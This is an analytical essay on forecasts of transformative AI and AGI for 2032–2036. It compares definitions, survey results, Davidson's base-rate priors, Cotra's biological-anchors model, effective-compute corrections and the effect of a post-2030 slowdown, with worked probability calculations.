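# Forecasts of transformative AI for 2032–2036, and whether social and technological timelines converge there

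## What a forecast for 2032–2036 says

Forecasts of transformative AI are estimates of when artificial intelligence will change society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Researchers produce them by surveying specialists, pooling the estimates of many forecasters, or extrapolating the growth of computing power and of what AI systems can do. Around 2020 the usual estimate was the middle of the century, but it has since moved earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) places the central estimates of prediction markets and of models based on computing power in the 2030s, with the forecasting platform Metaculus at about 2033 in early 2026. The research organisation RAND published the report; language models drafted most of its text, and the researchers directed and checked it. For *Shrinking AGI timelines*,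 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours looked at five groups of experts. All five had shortened their estimates in recent years, and none seemed especially reliable.

One claim about 2032–2036, meaning the five calendar years 2032 through 2036, is that AI forecasts made with different methods agree on the early to mid 2030s. A separate claim is that social turning points fall in the same years because some demographic, political or economic cycle reaches a crisis then. Transformative AI and a political crisis could each arrive without the other. For example, a political cycle could turn in 2034 with transformative AI still twenty years away. No established research body appears to publish the two together as one forecast for 2032–2036, and the joint window comes from comparing separate forecasts.

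That only works if the forecasts concern the same event, and often they don't.

### What the forecasts are about

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the term *transformative AI* for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. By his rough definition, such AI sets off a transition at least as great as the one that farming, or later industry, brought about. His detailed definition lists three descriptions, any one of which is enough:

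- AI that could do all the necessary work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- AI that could do the tasks making up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of world wages, at roughly the cost of employing people.
- An AI technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes the main driver of such a transition itself.

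Other writers have since used the term for both smaller and larger changes, so a date for "transformative AI" means little without the definition behind it. Open Philanthropy found that most people who encountered the definition pictured something much smaller, closer to the "fourth industrial revolution" of business literature. According to *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, part of the literature does use the term for smaller changes, on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, set the threshold at AI that replaces people in at least half of economically useful work. The philosopher Toby Ord, in a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, gave a median of 2038 for AI capable of taking over the world and of at least doubling the pace of scientific progress.

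The term *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) has the same problem. Loosely, it means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult on ten cognitive abilities, such as reasoning and memory, and leaves out physical skill. It uses a separate term, Replacement AI, for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, more effectively and affordably than people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports on a standing panel of AI experts and forecasters with strong track records, sets a higher bar for AGI. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at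 no more than five times the cost of human labour. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, sets the bar higher still, at AI that matches or beats the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It also forecasts a narrower milestone, the *automated coder*, which is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

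The largest surveys of AI researchers use the term *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines it as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The paper defines *full automation of labour* as the point when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply. For both questions, the researchers asked respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. An earlier survey by Müller and Bostrom used HLMI for the much weaker standard of machines that can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human, so HLMI dates from different surveys may refer to different capabilities.

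Some differences between forecast dates follow from the definitions alone. If milestone A cannot happen before milestone B, then A is never more likely than B to have happened by a given date, and its median date cannot be earlier. Machines cannot do every task before they can do half of all tasks, so a consistent forecaster must give HLMI the later date. In 2018, Gruetzemacher and his co-authors asked people at AI conferences about several such milestones. The pooled answers gave even odds in about 12 years for AI able to do 50% of the tasks people are paid for, 25 years for 90% and 50 years for 99%, a spread of almost four decades from the same set of respondents.

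By the same reasoning, HLMI should arrive no earlier than AGI as Hendrycks and colleagues define it. "Every task" includes installing the electrical wiring in a new house, but a system with no body could count as AGI without being able to do that. This ordering is only rough, because a large collection of specialised machines might reach HLMI with no single general system among them. Transformative AI is harder to place. Karnofsky meant it as the less restrictive term. A system that only speeds up science could transform the world while lacking many human abilities, so transformative AI could come before AGI. It could also come later, if the date refers to the transformation and not to the system that causes it.

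Differences in definition don't explain every gap between forecasts. Full automation of labour looks almost equivalent to HLMI, yet the researchers surveyed put it nearly seventy years later. Sarma and colleagues say the date is later because full automation requires economic deployment, but the survey told respondents to disregard deployment. Grace and colleagues suggest, among other possibilities, that some respondents may have ignored that instruction, but they do not claim to know the cause.

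### Capability, deployment and social change

What Sarma and colleagues do usefully separate is three stages that a single date tends to blur:

1. **A capability exists.** Some AI system has it for the first time, probably inside the company that built it.
2. **The capability is in operation.** Widely used products or workflows include it, but broad effects on society have yet to appear.
3. **Society measurably changes.** Productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states begin to shift on a significant scale.

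Computer scientists mostly forecast the first stage and economists the third. In RAND's example, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

The definitions above sit at different points on this scale. HLMI belongs to the first stage or slightly before it, since for individual tasks in the survey "feasible" meant that a leading laboratory could build the system within a year if it chose to. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI must be on sale, which puts it at the edge of the second stage. Under its rough definition, transformative AI seems to belong to the third, but Open Philanthropy suggests that AI could "lock in" a transformation well before anyone could measure it. Similarly, the eventual effects of the industrial revolution may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, although most of them came later.

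This matters for the claim that social and technological timelines converge. A demographic or political turning point is an event in society, so it should be compared with a third-stage AI date, but most published AI dates are first-stage. If a capability appears in 2034 and takes ten years to change the economy, the social effect arrives in 2044, outside the window. The lag might be much shorter for software, or much longer, as it was for electricity in American factories, but the comparison has to include it.

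### Reading a date as a distribution

A forecaster who says "2034" is normally summarizing a probability distribution, which spreads the chance of arrival over many years. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, each respondent supplied only three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a gamma distribution (a flexible curve with a long right-hand tail) to each person's three points, then averaged the curves. The average curve is wide partly because individuals are unsure and partly because they disagree. Charts of such curves may also show a narrow confidence band, which describes how precisely the survey has measured the average opinion. The band shrinks as more people answer, even if none of them becomes surer about AI.

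Forecasters usually report the *median*, the date by which they think there is a 50% chance that the event will have happened. The *mode* is the most likely year. In AI forecasts, the median tends to be later than the mode, because the range of possible dates starts at the present and has a long tail into the future.

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrects press reports that compared the group's old mode with its newer medians. The scenario was named after the mode, 2027, which was the most likely year, but Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, already had a median of 2028 for AGI when it came out in April 2025. By January 2026 his median was December 2030, so measuring from the mode overstates the shift in his forecast by about a year. The group has since revised its dates again. The correction also warns against confusing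 the median of a model's simulated arrival dates with the date the model produces when every input is set to its median, because the two can differ considerably.

An 80% interval usually leaves a 10% chance on each side, while the range between the 25th and 75th percentiles holds only half the probability. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* uses guessed 80% intervals for many of the forecasters on its chart, because they had stated different kinds of ranges.

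The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Because these dates are conditional, the overall chances are lower, at about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% by 2050 and 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% by 2065, which puts even odds somewhere between those years. This arithmetic is rough because the two medians come from separate questions and may not describe any one panellist.

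Other forecasts assume different conditions. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so anyone who expects a war, a shortage of money or a deliberate pause would put the dates later. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume no major disruption to science when dating HLMI, but gave no such instruction for full automation of labour.

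### How much probability falls in the window

The chance that a forecaster gives to the window itself is

share = F(end of 2036) − F(end of 2031),

which is the probability of arrival by the end of the window minus the probability of arrival before it opens. A median alone does not supply either number.

Take an invented forecaster looking ahead from 1 January 2027, whose waiting time in years follows a lognormal distribution (the logarithm of the waiting time follows the ordinary bell curve). The median wait is 7.5 years, which lands in the middle of 2034, the exact centre of the window. The standard deviation of the logarithm, σ, is 1. Then

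F(t) = Φ(ln(t / 7.5) / σ),

where t is now the number of years waited and Φ is the cumulative bell curve. The end of 2031 is 5 years away and the end of 2036 is 10 years away, so

F(5) = Φ(−0.405) ≈ 0.34 and F(10) = Φ(0.288) ≈ 0.61,

and the window's share is about 27%. Another 34% lies before 2032 and 39% after 2036. Almost three quarters of the probability is outside a window that the median hits dead centre. The year 2034 itself gets about 5%. The likeliest single year is 2029, with a little under 9%, and the mean arrival date is in 2039, so one and the same belief could produce a headline with any of three years in it.

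The window's share of the probability depends mostly on the spread. Halving σ to 0.5 with the same median raises that share to about 51%, and the 80% interval then runs from the end of 2030 to early 2041. With this shape of curve, a forecaster would have to be 80% confident that transformative AI will arrive within a particular span of roughly a decade before giving the window slightly better than even odds.

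In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that few people can claim to know enough to give a narrow range of dates. Well-informed people still disagree about when transformative AI will arrive, and a forecaster who gives a narrow range leaves almost no chance that equally informed opponents understand the matter better. This is a strong argument against adopting one camp's confidence, but a weaker one against a forecaster who has a well-tested model of the trend, if any such forecaster exists.

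Published figures can at least limit the probability that AGI or HLMI arrives in 2032–2036. On the Forecasting Research Institute's numbers, the chance of AGI by 2039 is about 0.8 × 0.25 = 20%, so the chance for 2032–2036 must be smaller. The HLMI survey gave 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. Those two points alone are consistent with any probability from 0 to 40% for 2032–2036, and the estimate within that range depends on the fitted curve.

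The hypothetical forecaster gives transformative AI a 27% chance of arriving between 2032 and 2036. The chance that transformative AI and a social turning point both arrive in those years can therefore be no higher than 27%, even if the turning point were certain.

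## Base rates, computing power and the year 2036

Many AI forecasts give a probability for 2036, the last year of the window, because of a statement that Open Philanthropy published in May 2016. In it, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. The 20 years end in 2036, but he didn't single out that year as likely. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support a probability of at least 10%, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%.

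Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was deciding how much to spend on reducing risks from AI. Karnofsky cited the 20-year probability in his companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, as part of the case for making this work a priority. A probability of at least 10% was enough for that decision, so he didn't need a median.

Most of Karnofsky's evidence came from conversations that he could not document. He gave little weight to surveys, because he suspected that respondents answered without much thought. He relied more on long discussions with three researchers who were also his friends, Jacob Steinhardt, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah. Amodei and Olah later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. The three researchers were working with three colleagues to list the kinds of reasoning that AI could not yet reproduce. Nothing on the list clearly required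 decades of trial and error, and the group's combined views implied a chance of 10% or more. Karnofsky acknowledged that his advisers were junior and unrepresentative, and that estimating the date at all might be futile.

Later reports from the same organisation kept the 2036 date. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) reported the chance of AGI by the end of that year "for concreteness and historical reasons", presumably meaning Karnofsky's horizon. *AI Timelines* (Karnofsky, 2021) put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. By then, only 15 years of Karnofsky's original 20-year horizon remained. Assuming the same chance every year, 10% over 20 years is equivalent to 7.6% over 15, so repeating "more than 10%" was a slight upward revision, if these lower bounds can be treated as estimates.

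Karnofsky also compared what several methods implied for 2036:

| Method | By 2036 | Even odds by | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers (HLMI) | about 20% | about 2060 | about 70% |
| Cotra's biological anchors | more than 10% | about 2055 | about 80% |
| Davidson's base rates | 8% | after 2100 | 20% |

Karnofsky chose the year 2036 and looked up what each method gave for it, so the table does not show three methods converging on that year. Under all three, AI of this kind would probably not arrive by then.

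### Davidson's base rates

A base rate is how often comparable events have happened, leaving aside the details of the case. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year usually taken as the start of AI research, and who learns each year only how much effort has gone into the field and that AGI does not exist yet. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He then asked what chance this person should give, in 2021, of AGI arriving by 2036.

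The traditional tool for such problems is Laplace's rule of succession. After N failures and no successes, it gives the next attempt a chance of 1/(N + 2). If each year counts as one attempt, 64 years of failure leave a chance of 1/66 for the next year. The chance of failing for another 16 years is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 0.80,

so AGI has about a 20% chance of arriving by 2036.

Davidson rejected this answer because of where the rule starts. Before any attempt, it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten years, which is absurd for an ambitious research project. He replaced the starting chance of 1/2 with a much smaller one, 1/m. In the version he preferred, the chance of success in the next year after n failures is 1/(m + n). Multiplying the chances of failure over k further years, almost everything cancels, as it did above, and the chance of at least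 one success is

P = k / (m + n + k − 1).

With m = 300, n = 64 and k = 16, this gives 16/379, or about 4.2%. Laplace's rule is the same formula with m = 2.

The result depends almost entirely on m. The chance by 2036 is 8.9% if m is 100 and 1.5% if m is 1,000. A starting chance of 1/300 a year implies even odds of success only after 299 years of work, so 64 years of failure are weak evidence and reduce the yearly chance only to 1/364.

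Davidson based his value of m on four reference classes, or groups of comparable cases. He thought the most informative was ambitious technologies that an established scientific field is trying to build. His 11 successful examples took a median of 75 years, but they left out the fields that failed, so his estimates for this class ran from a conservative 1/300 to an optimistic 1/50. He derived an upper limit of 1/130 from the history of technologies that transformed work and society. The best data are for notable mathematical conjectures, which have about a 1/170 chance of being solved each year, but he doubted that solving one is much like building AGI. He used the last class, all the transformative technologies that scientists were pursuing in 2020, to check the others. If the same reasoning predicted a very large number of breakthroughs among them, the starting chance had to be too high.

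He called all of these arguments fairly weak, and thought others could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. The formula is exact, but its main input is a judgement, because the reference class with good data has little to do with AGI and the most relevant class is a hand-picked list.

One reader of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, an explainer by the research group Epoch AI, made the more basic objection that AI research has no clear first trial, and that the chance of succeeding on it would have no bearing on later ones. Davidson had anticipated part of this, and treated the trials as a convenient way to spread probability over the total effort that AGI might need. When he tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order, the yearly chances after a few decades were within a factor of two of those from his formula. This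 is a fair defence of the formula, but it doesn't help anyone choose m.

Another limitation of the method is that, when it counts by calendar year, no choice of m can make 2032–2036 more likely than 2027–2031. Each year without success slightly lowers the estimated chance of success in the next. The formula gives 2.9% by the end of 2031 and 4.2% by the end of 2036, so the 2032–2036 window gets about 1.3%, slightly less than the five years before it.

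### Counting effort instead of years

A calendar year is a poor unit for a trial if the field is growing quickly, so Davidson tried counting each 1% increase in total researcher-years as one trial. Under steady growth, the number of trials in a year is proportional to the logarithm of the yearly growth factor (1.11 for 11% growth).

He took 4.3% a year as typical growth, from the number of American researchers between 1930 and 2014. AI papers had grown by about 11% a year over the previous two decades. A year of AI research is then worth about ln(1.11)/ln(1.043) ≈ 2.5 ordinary years. The 64 years of failure become about 159 and the 16 years to 2036 become about 40, so

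P ≈ 40 / (300 + 159 + 40 − 1) ≈ 8%.

Faster growth increases the number of past failures as well as the number of future attempts. It still raises the total chance, because the initial 300 now has less weight.

Computing power grew faster still. In this version, each 1% increase in the computation used for the largest AI system to date counted as a trial. Davidson counted from the amount of computation one dollar could buy in 1956 up to GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, which he estimated took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations and $4.6 million to train. His central result for 2036 was 7% if the largest training run that year cost $100 million, and 13% if it cost $100 billion. Comparisons with human brains and evolution raised his overall estimate for this method to 15%.

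The $100 million assumption was meant to be cautious. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4 had cost more than that to train, thirteen years earlier than assumed.

Davidson combined the methods by giving initial weights of 30% each to years, researchers and computing power, and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then adjusted the weights for the failure to build AGI so far. The result was the 8% in Karnofsky's table, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

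None of these versions uses evidence about how close AI is to human abilities. Davidson listed this as a weakness and noted that some people consider such evidence the most important. He also thought the omission made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems of 2021 were obviously far from AGI. By 2026 the same omission probably makes the figures too low, because it leaves out almost everything that has persuaded forecasters to move their dates.

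### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors*, did try to measure the distance that remained. She asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative system and when someone would be able to afford it. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, an explainer by the blogger Scott Alexander, sets out the procedure, which amounts to the following steps:

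1. Estimate how much computation a human brain performs.
2. Estimate how much computation it would take, with the algorithms of 2020, to train an artificial neural network that does as much.
3. Project how quickly better algorithms will reduce that requirement.
4. Project how quickly the price of computation will fall.
5. Project how much a company or government will be willing to spend on one training run.
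6. For each future year, calculate the chance that the affordable computation exceeds the requirement.

Davidson quotes his colleague Joseph Carlsmith's median estimate for the brain, which works out at about 10¹⁵ operations per second. The computation needed to train a system like the brain is much less certain than the computation needed to run one. Cotra estimated it using several reference points, or anchors. At the low end, a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations from birth to age 30. At the high end, she estimated that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history performed about 10⁴¹.

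Between these lay estimates for training a neural network about as powerful as the brain. They depended on how long the system must act before it learns whether it did well, which Cotra called the horizon. Predicting the next word gives feedback almost at once, whereas running a company may take years. The requirement is roughly

operations per second × horizon in seconds × number of training examples.

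Commenters on Cotra's later post *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* cite a median of 22 trillion examples from her report. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, training on that many examples would require about 2 × 10²⁸ operations with a horizon of one second, 8 × 10³¹ with a horizon of one hour, and 7 × 10³⁵ with a horizon of one year. These simplified figures show how wide the uncertainty is. The smallest is about 70,000 times the number of operations used to train GPT-3, and the largest is about two trillion times that number.

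Steps 3 to 5 combine into *effective compute*, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains in the efficiency of algorithms:

effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic gain.

If new algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result, effective compute doubles on the same hardware. Cotra assumed that algorithmic efficiency would double about every two and a half years, which would multiply effective compute by about 84 between 2020 and 2036. From her draft, Davidson took a hundredfold fall in the price of computation over the same period and a high-end estimate of $100 billion in spending on one training run. Starting from GPT-3, these assumptions give about 5 × 10³¹ operations of effective compute in 2036, well above the one-second requirement and just below the one-hour requirement.

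Cotra's central spending forecast was lower, and she spread her probability over all the anchors. Her model gave about a 9% chance that someone could afford the training run by 2031 and about 17% by 2036, so the window's share was about 8%. The median was around 2050. (Summaries differ by a few years, which is why Karnofsky's table has 2055.)

In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, Cotra defined transformative AI as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. Her model, however, estimates when somebody could afford to train such software, not when it would have that effect on growth. Any delay in building, training or deploying it would have to be added to the model's date.

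### The 2022 revision

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. In 2020 she had given it a 15% chance by 2036. Her median moved from about 2050 to about 2040 over those two years.

The revised figures leave 20% (35 − 15) for the six years from 2031 to 2036. Spread evenly, that is 3.3 percentage points a year, or about 17% for 2032–2036, roughly double what her 2020 model gave that window. The next four years get another 15 points, or 3.75 a year, so her forecast was slightly more concentrated just after the window than in it. The yearly figure then drops to one point in the 2040s. One commenter, who found this drop too steep, calculated that if transformative AI had not arrived by 2036, her numbers implied a 23% chance of its arriving in the following four years. Such jumps at the dates she happened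 to quote suggest that her numbers were rough and do not identify a precise peak.

She changed her forecast because she had lowered the bar for transformative AI, thought it more likely that training with short horizons would be enough, and had been surprised by progress. Only the last reason is clearly evidence of how fast AI is developing. Lowering the bar changed what she was forecasting, so part of the ten-year shift would have happened even if AI had developed exactly as she expected in 2020.

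### Feedback, and a method without brains

Cotra's 2020 model projected progress in algorithms and hardware as if AI would contribute nothing to research. Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy kept her framework and added that contribution. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of cognitive tasks, including some of the work of improving algorithms and chips, and those improvements increase effective compute further. Davidson defines AGI as AI that could readily do essentially all cognitive tasks.

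The feedback shortens the last stage of progress toward AGI most, because AI can do little research at the start. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports that Davidson estimated about three years between AI able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI able to do all of them. Adding the feedback moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043.

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, also from 2023, bases its estimate on the prediction error of language models instead of on the brain. Language models learn to predict the next word, and as computing power grows, their average error falls in a regular way towards a floor that reflects how unpredictable human writing is. The gap between the error and the floor measures how much evidence each word gives an ideal judge trying to tell the model's text from a person's. If the gap is 0.1 in natural-logarithm units, the judge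 needs about ln(20)/0.1 ≈ 30 words to reach odds of 20 to 1. If it shrinks to 0.001, the judge needs about 3,000 words.

Extending the trend shows how much computation a model would need before its text passes for human over the length of, say, a scientific paper. A system that could reliably do this could presumably do much of the research as well. Epoch therefore treated the result as an upper limit on the computation needed, since a more efficient way of training might work sooner. With its original settings, Epoch's forecasting model gave a median date for transformative AI in the 2030s.

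I find one step hard to accept without more argument, namely that imitating finished papers amounts to doing research.

A paper records work already done, and a model could learn to write convincing reports of experiments that nobody ran. An ideal judge would eventually distinguish these from real reports, but only if the trend continues far beyond the range measured so far.

### Which inputs events have overtaken

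In February 2026, Alexander revisited Cotra's forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten. He judged that her approach had held up well. AI had improved largely because companies built enormous data centres, as she expected, and her projections of spending and hardware prices were close. But he no longer found a median in the 2050s plausible.

The largest error was in algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed gains of about 30% a year, but later data from Epoch put them at about 200%, a tripling every year. Her main source was a study of image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that by 2019 a program needed 44 times less computation to match AlexNet, a well-known 2012 system, which is a halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate because researchers can optimize directly for a narrow test but not for a transformative system that doesn't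 exist yet. According to Alexander, later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

In 2025 John Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's model. According to Alexander, effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year in the earlier forecasts but 10.7-fold in reality. *Takeoff speeds update*, which also reruns the model on Epoch's data, gives 2.5-fold for the forecasts and about 12-fold for actual growth. Either correction moves the model's result to around 2030.

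A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that transformative AI needs 12 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more effective compute than GPT-3, which is about the distance Alexander has in mind. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, covering that distance takes 12/log₁₀(g) years. Starting in 2020:

| Yearly growth | Years needed | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 30 | about 2050 |
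| 3.6-fold | 22 | about 2042 |
| 10.7-fold | 12 | about 2032 |
| 12-fold | 11 | about 2031 |

Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress, from 1.3-fold to threefold a year, raises combined growth from 3.6-fold to about 8.3-fold a year and moves the forecast date from 2042 to 2033. Changing a single input can therefore move this kind of forecast from well after the 2032–2036 window to inside it. The calculation assumes steady growth, which shortages of money, chips or electricity could end.

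The corrected figure for algorithms is uncertain too. Researchers usually infer it by comparing models from different years. If the developers with the best algorithms also use the most computing power, researchers can mistakenly attribute gains from algorithms to hardware, which makes the estimate too low. If the best algorithms come from developers with little computing power, the estimate is too high.

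Agreement with recent opinion is also a weak test of the corrected model. Alexander credits the method because, with better inputs, it gives a date near 2030, in line with what many forecasters believed by 2026, although AGI had not arrived when he wrote. Events have tested the projections of spending, prices and algorithms, but not whether a given amount of effective compute is enough for AGI, which also affects the date.

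### Whether brain comparisons constrain the date

Forecasters have compared computers with brains for decades to predict when AGI will arrive, and their dates have varied widely. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) recounts that the roboticist Hans Moravec used such a comparison in 1988 to predict AGI in 2010, then moved the date to 2040 in 1999. Around 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg both predicted the late 2020s. Cotra used a more careful version of the comparison and got 2050.

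Her anchors range from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ operations. Computing power would take 17 years to cover that range if it grew tenfold a year, and about 43 years if it grew 2.5-fold a year. The lowest anchor was not enough for AGI, since training runs passed 10²⁴ operations within a few years of GPT-3 without producing it. The highest is so large that it rules out very little.

Alexander replies that the extremes roughly cancel. If Cotra had kept only the anchor he finds most plausible, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, her median would hardly have changed. He says he can't tell whether this was good design or luck. The other anchors mainly widened the spread of her forecast.

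Research on training data gives another reason to doubt that the brain sets the requirement. Cotra assumed that a network with N adjustable parameters needs training data in proportion to N^0.8. In 2022 DeepMind's study of a model called Chinchilla indicated that data should grow in proportion to N itself, so a network a thousand times larger would need a thousand times the data instead of about 250 times. That fourfold difference is small on a scale of 12 orders of magnitude, but a commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* argued that the finding also weakens the comparison with brains. An animal can't easily get more data, because it would have to live longer or take in information faster, so evolution may have made brains bigger than they would otherwise need to be. An AI company can collect more data, so it might match a brain using a much smaller network. Another commenter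 replied that people learn from far less text than language models do, which suggests that the brain is the more efficient learner and pushes the estimated requirement up instead of down.

Alexander also reviews other criticisms made at the time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, distrusted the anchors and expected some new method to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander thinks that no such break had occurred by early 2026, but that Yudkowsky was right to expect AI sooner than 2050. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that a complicated-looking model might depend on one or two guesses, and mentioned algorithmic progress almost in passing. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that Cotra had used single values for some of the main inputs when she should have used ranges. This made the model overconfident, and it gave less than a 10%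 chance to dates as early as the 2026 median.

Hobbhahn's point seems to me the most useful of these for anyone reading a compute-based date today.

A wrong central estimate is forgivable if the stated range contains the truth. In Cotra's report, a range around algorithmic progress would have moved much more probability into the 2030s. Forecasters might also adjust such inputs until the answer looks reasonable. Soon after the report came out, at least one reader changed its inputs to suit his own views and got a median near 2030.

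### Where the same methods point now

The older dates are best treated as past forecasts rather than current ones. According to one later comparison, Cotra came to give 2031 or 2032 about five times the probability that her 2020 model had, or close to even odds. The comparison is inexact because her newer forecast concerned a weaker milestone than transformative AI, and the 2020 model estimated only when training would become affordable.

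*Takeoff speeds update*, the rerun of Davidson's model, puts full automation of the economy in 2027 or 2028 in its central scenario, 2026 in an aggressive one and 2035 in a conservative one. In Cotra's 2020 model, 2032–2036 was a surprisingly early outcome. With updated inputs, the same kind of model gives a date in that window only on conservative assumptions.

The AI Futures Project still uses effective compute but has replaced the brain as the basis for estimating how much is needed. The original version of the model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* based its estimate of the effective compute an automated coder needs on measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete.

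## If growth in computing power slows around 2030

The corrected compute-based forecasts point to the early 2030s only if effective compute keeps growing about tenfold a year until then. Much of the past growth came from increases that companies cannot repeat for long, such as spending several times more on each new generation of models. If growth slows before AGI arrives, the chance that it arrives in any given year should also fall, and arrival in 2032–2036 would be less likely than past trends suggest.

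Benjamin Todd made this argument in 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (2025). Effective compute was growing about 12-fold a year, and computing power alone more than fourfold. Todd expected the drivers of progress to continue until 2028 and perhaps until 2032. If they did, by around 2028 someone would have trained a model with 300,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was equally large, and GPT-2, a 2019 model, could barely stay on topic for a few paragraphs.

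After that, he thought, money, electricity, chips and researchers would all become harder to find. Either AI would be good enough by then to help pay for and carry out its own development, or progress would slow. He gave the two outcomes about even odds, but said his estimate moved between 30% and 80% depending on the day. His threshold was AI that can contribute meaningfully to AI research. He thought AI that does almost all remote work more cheaply than people might well take longer.

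Todd has since softened the argument. The 2025 version of the 80,000 Hours article said that progress would most likely slow "significantly" if AI had not reached that threshold by about 2030. Since an update in October 2026, it says only that progress will start to slow. In *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, Todd describes a scenario he now finds quite likely, in which progress perhaps slows gradually after 2028, researchers overcome the last obstacles sometime in the 2030s, and AI then speeds up its own development later in that decade. Under this scenario, AGI could arrive in the mid-2030s, which the 2025 argument had made comparatively unlikely.

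### How a slowdown changes the window's share

The *yearly hazard* is the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. Suppose it is 12% every year from 2027. The chance that AGI has still not arrived by the end of 2031 is 0.88⁵ ≈ 0.53, so the chance that it arrives in 2032–2036 is

0.53 × (1 − 0.88⁵) ≈ 25%.

Now suppose the hazard drops to 4% from 2031 onwards. The chance of no AGI by the end of 2031 is 0.88⁴ × 0.96 ≈ 0.58, and the window's share becomes

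0.58 × (1 − 0.96⁵) ≈ 11%.

| | 12% every year | 4% from 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2031 | 47% | 42% |
| 2032–2036 | 25% | 11% |
| After 2036 | 28% | 47% |
| Median date | 2032 | 2035 |

The chance of AGI arriving in the 2032–2036 window falls by more than half, with most of the lost probability moving to later years, though the median stays inside the window in both cases and moves closer to its centre.

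These hazards are invented, but we can estimate how much growth would have to slow to cut the hazard by two thirds. Suppose AGI needs some unknown amount of effective compute, and each further factor of ten is equally likely to be enough. The hazard is then roughly proportional to the logarithm of yearly growth, so it falls to a third if growth falls from 12-fold to 12^(1/3) ≈ 2.3-fold a year. Effective compute would grow at about that rate if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grew by 50% a year, since 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

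Todd also used 50% growth as an example, and calculated that a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take over 14 years instead of 2.5. The 14-year figure fits 50% growth in effective compute as a whole. If computing power and algorithms each improved by 50%, the same leap would take nearly eight years.

### Which inputs run short, and when

Money was the first limit on Todd's list. In 2025 he thought a training run costing about $10 billion, on a cluster costing tens of billions, would be affordable by 2028. Another tenfold increase would cost hundreds of billions, more than the largest technology companies earn in a year, and the step after that would cost trillions.

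The systems that trained the leading models of 2024 cost about $4–5 billion to build, and the largest site planned for 2026 was expected to cost $22–35 billion. If costs kept rising at that rate, about sixfold every two years, a single system would cost around $150 billion in 2028, $900 billion in 2030 and more than $5 trillion in 2032, the first year of the forecast window.

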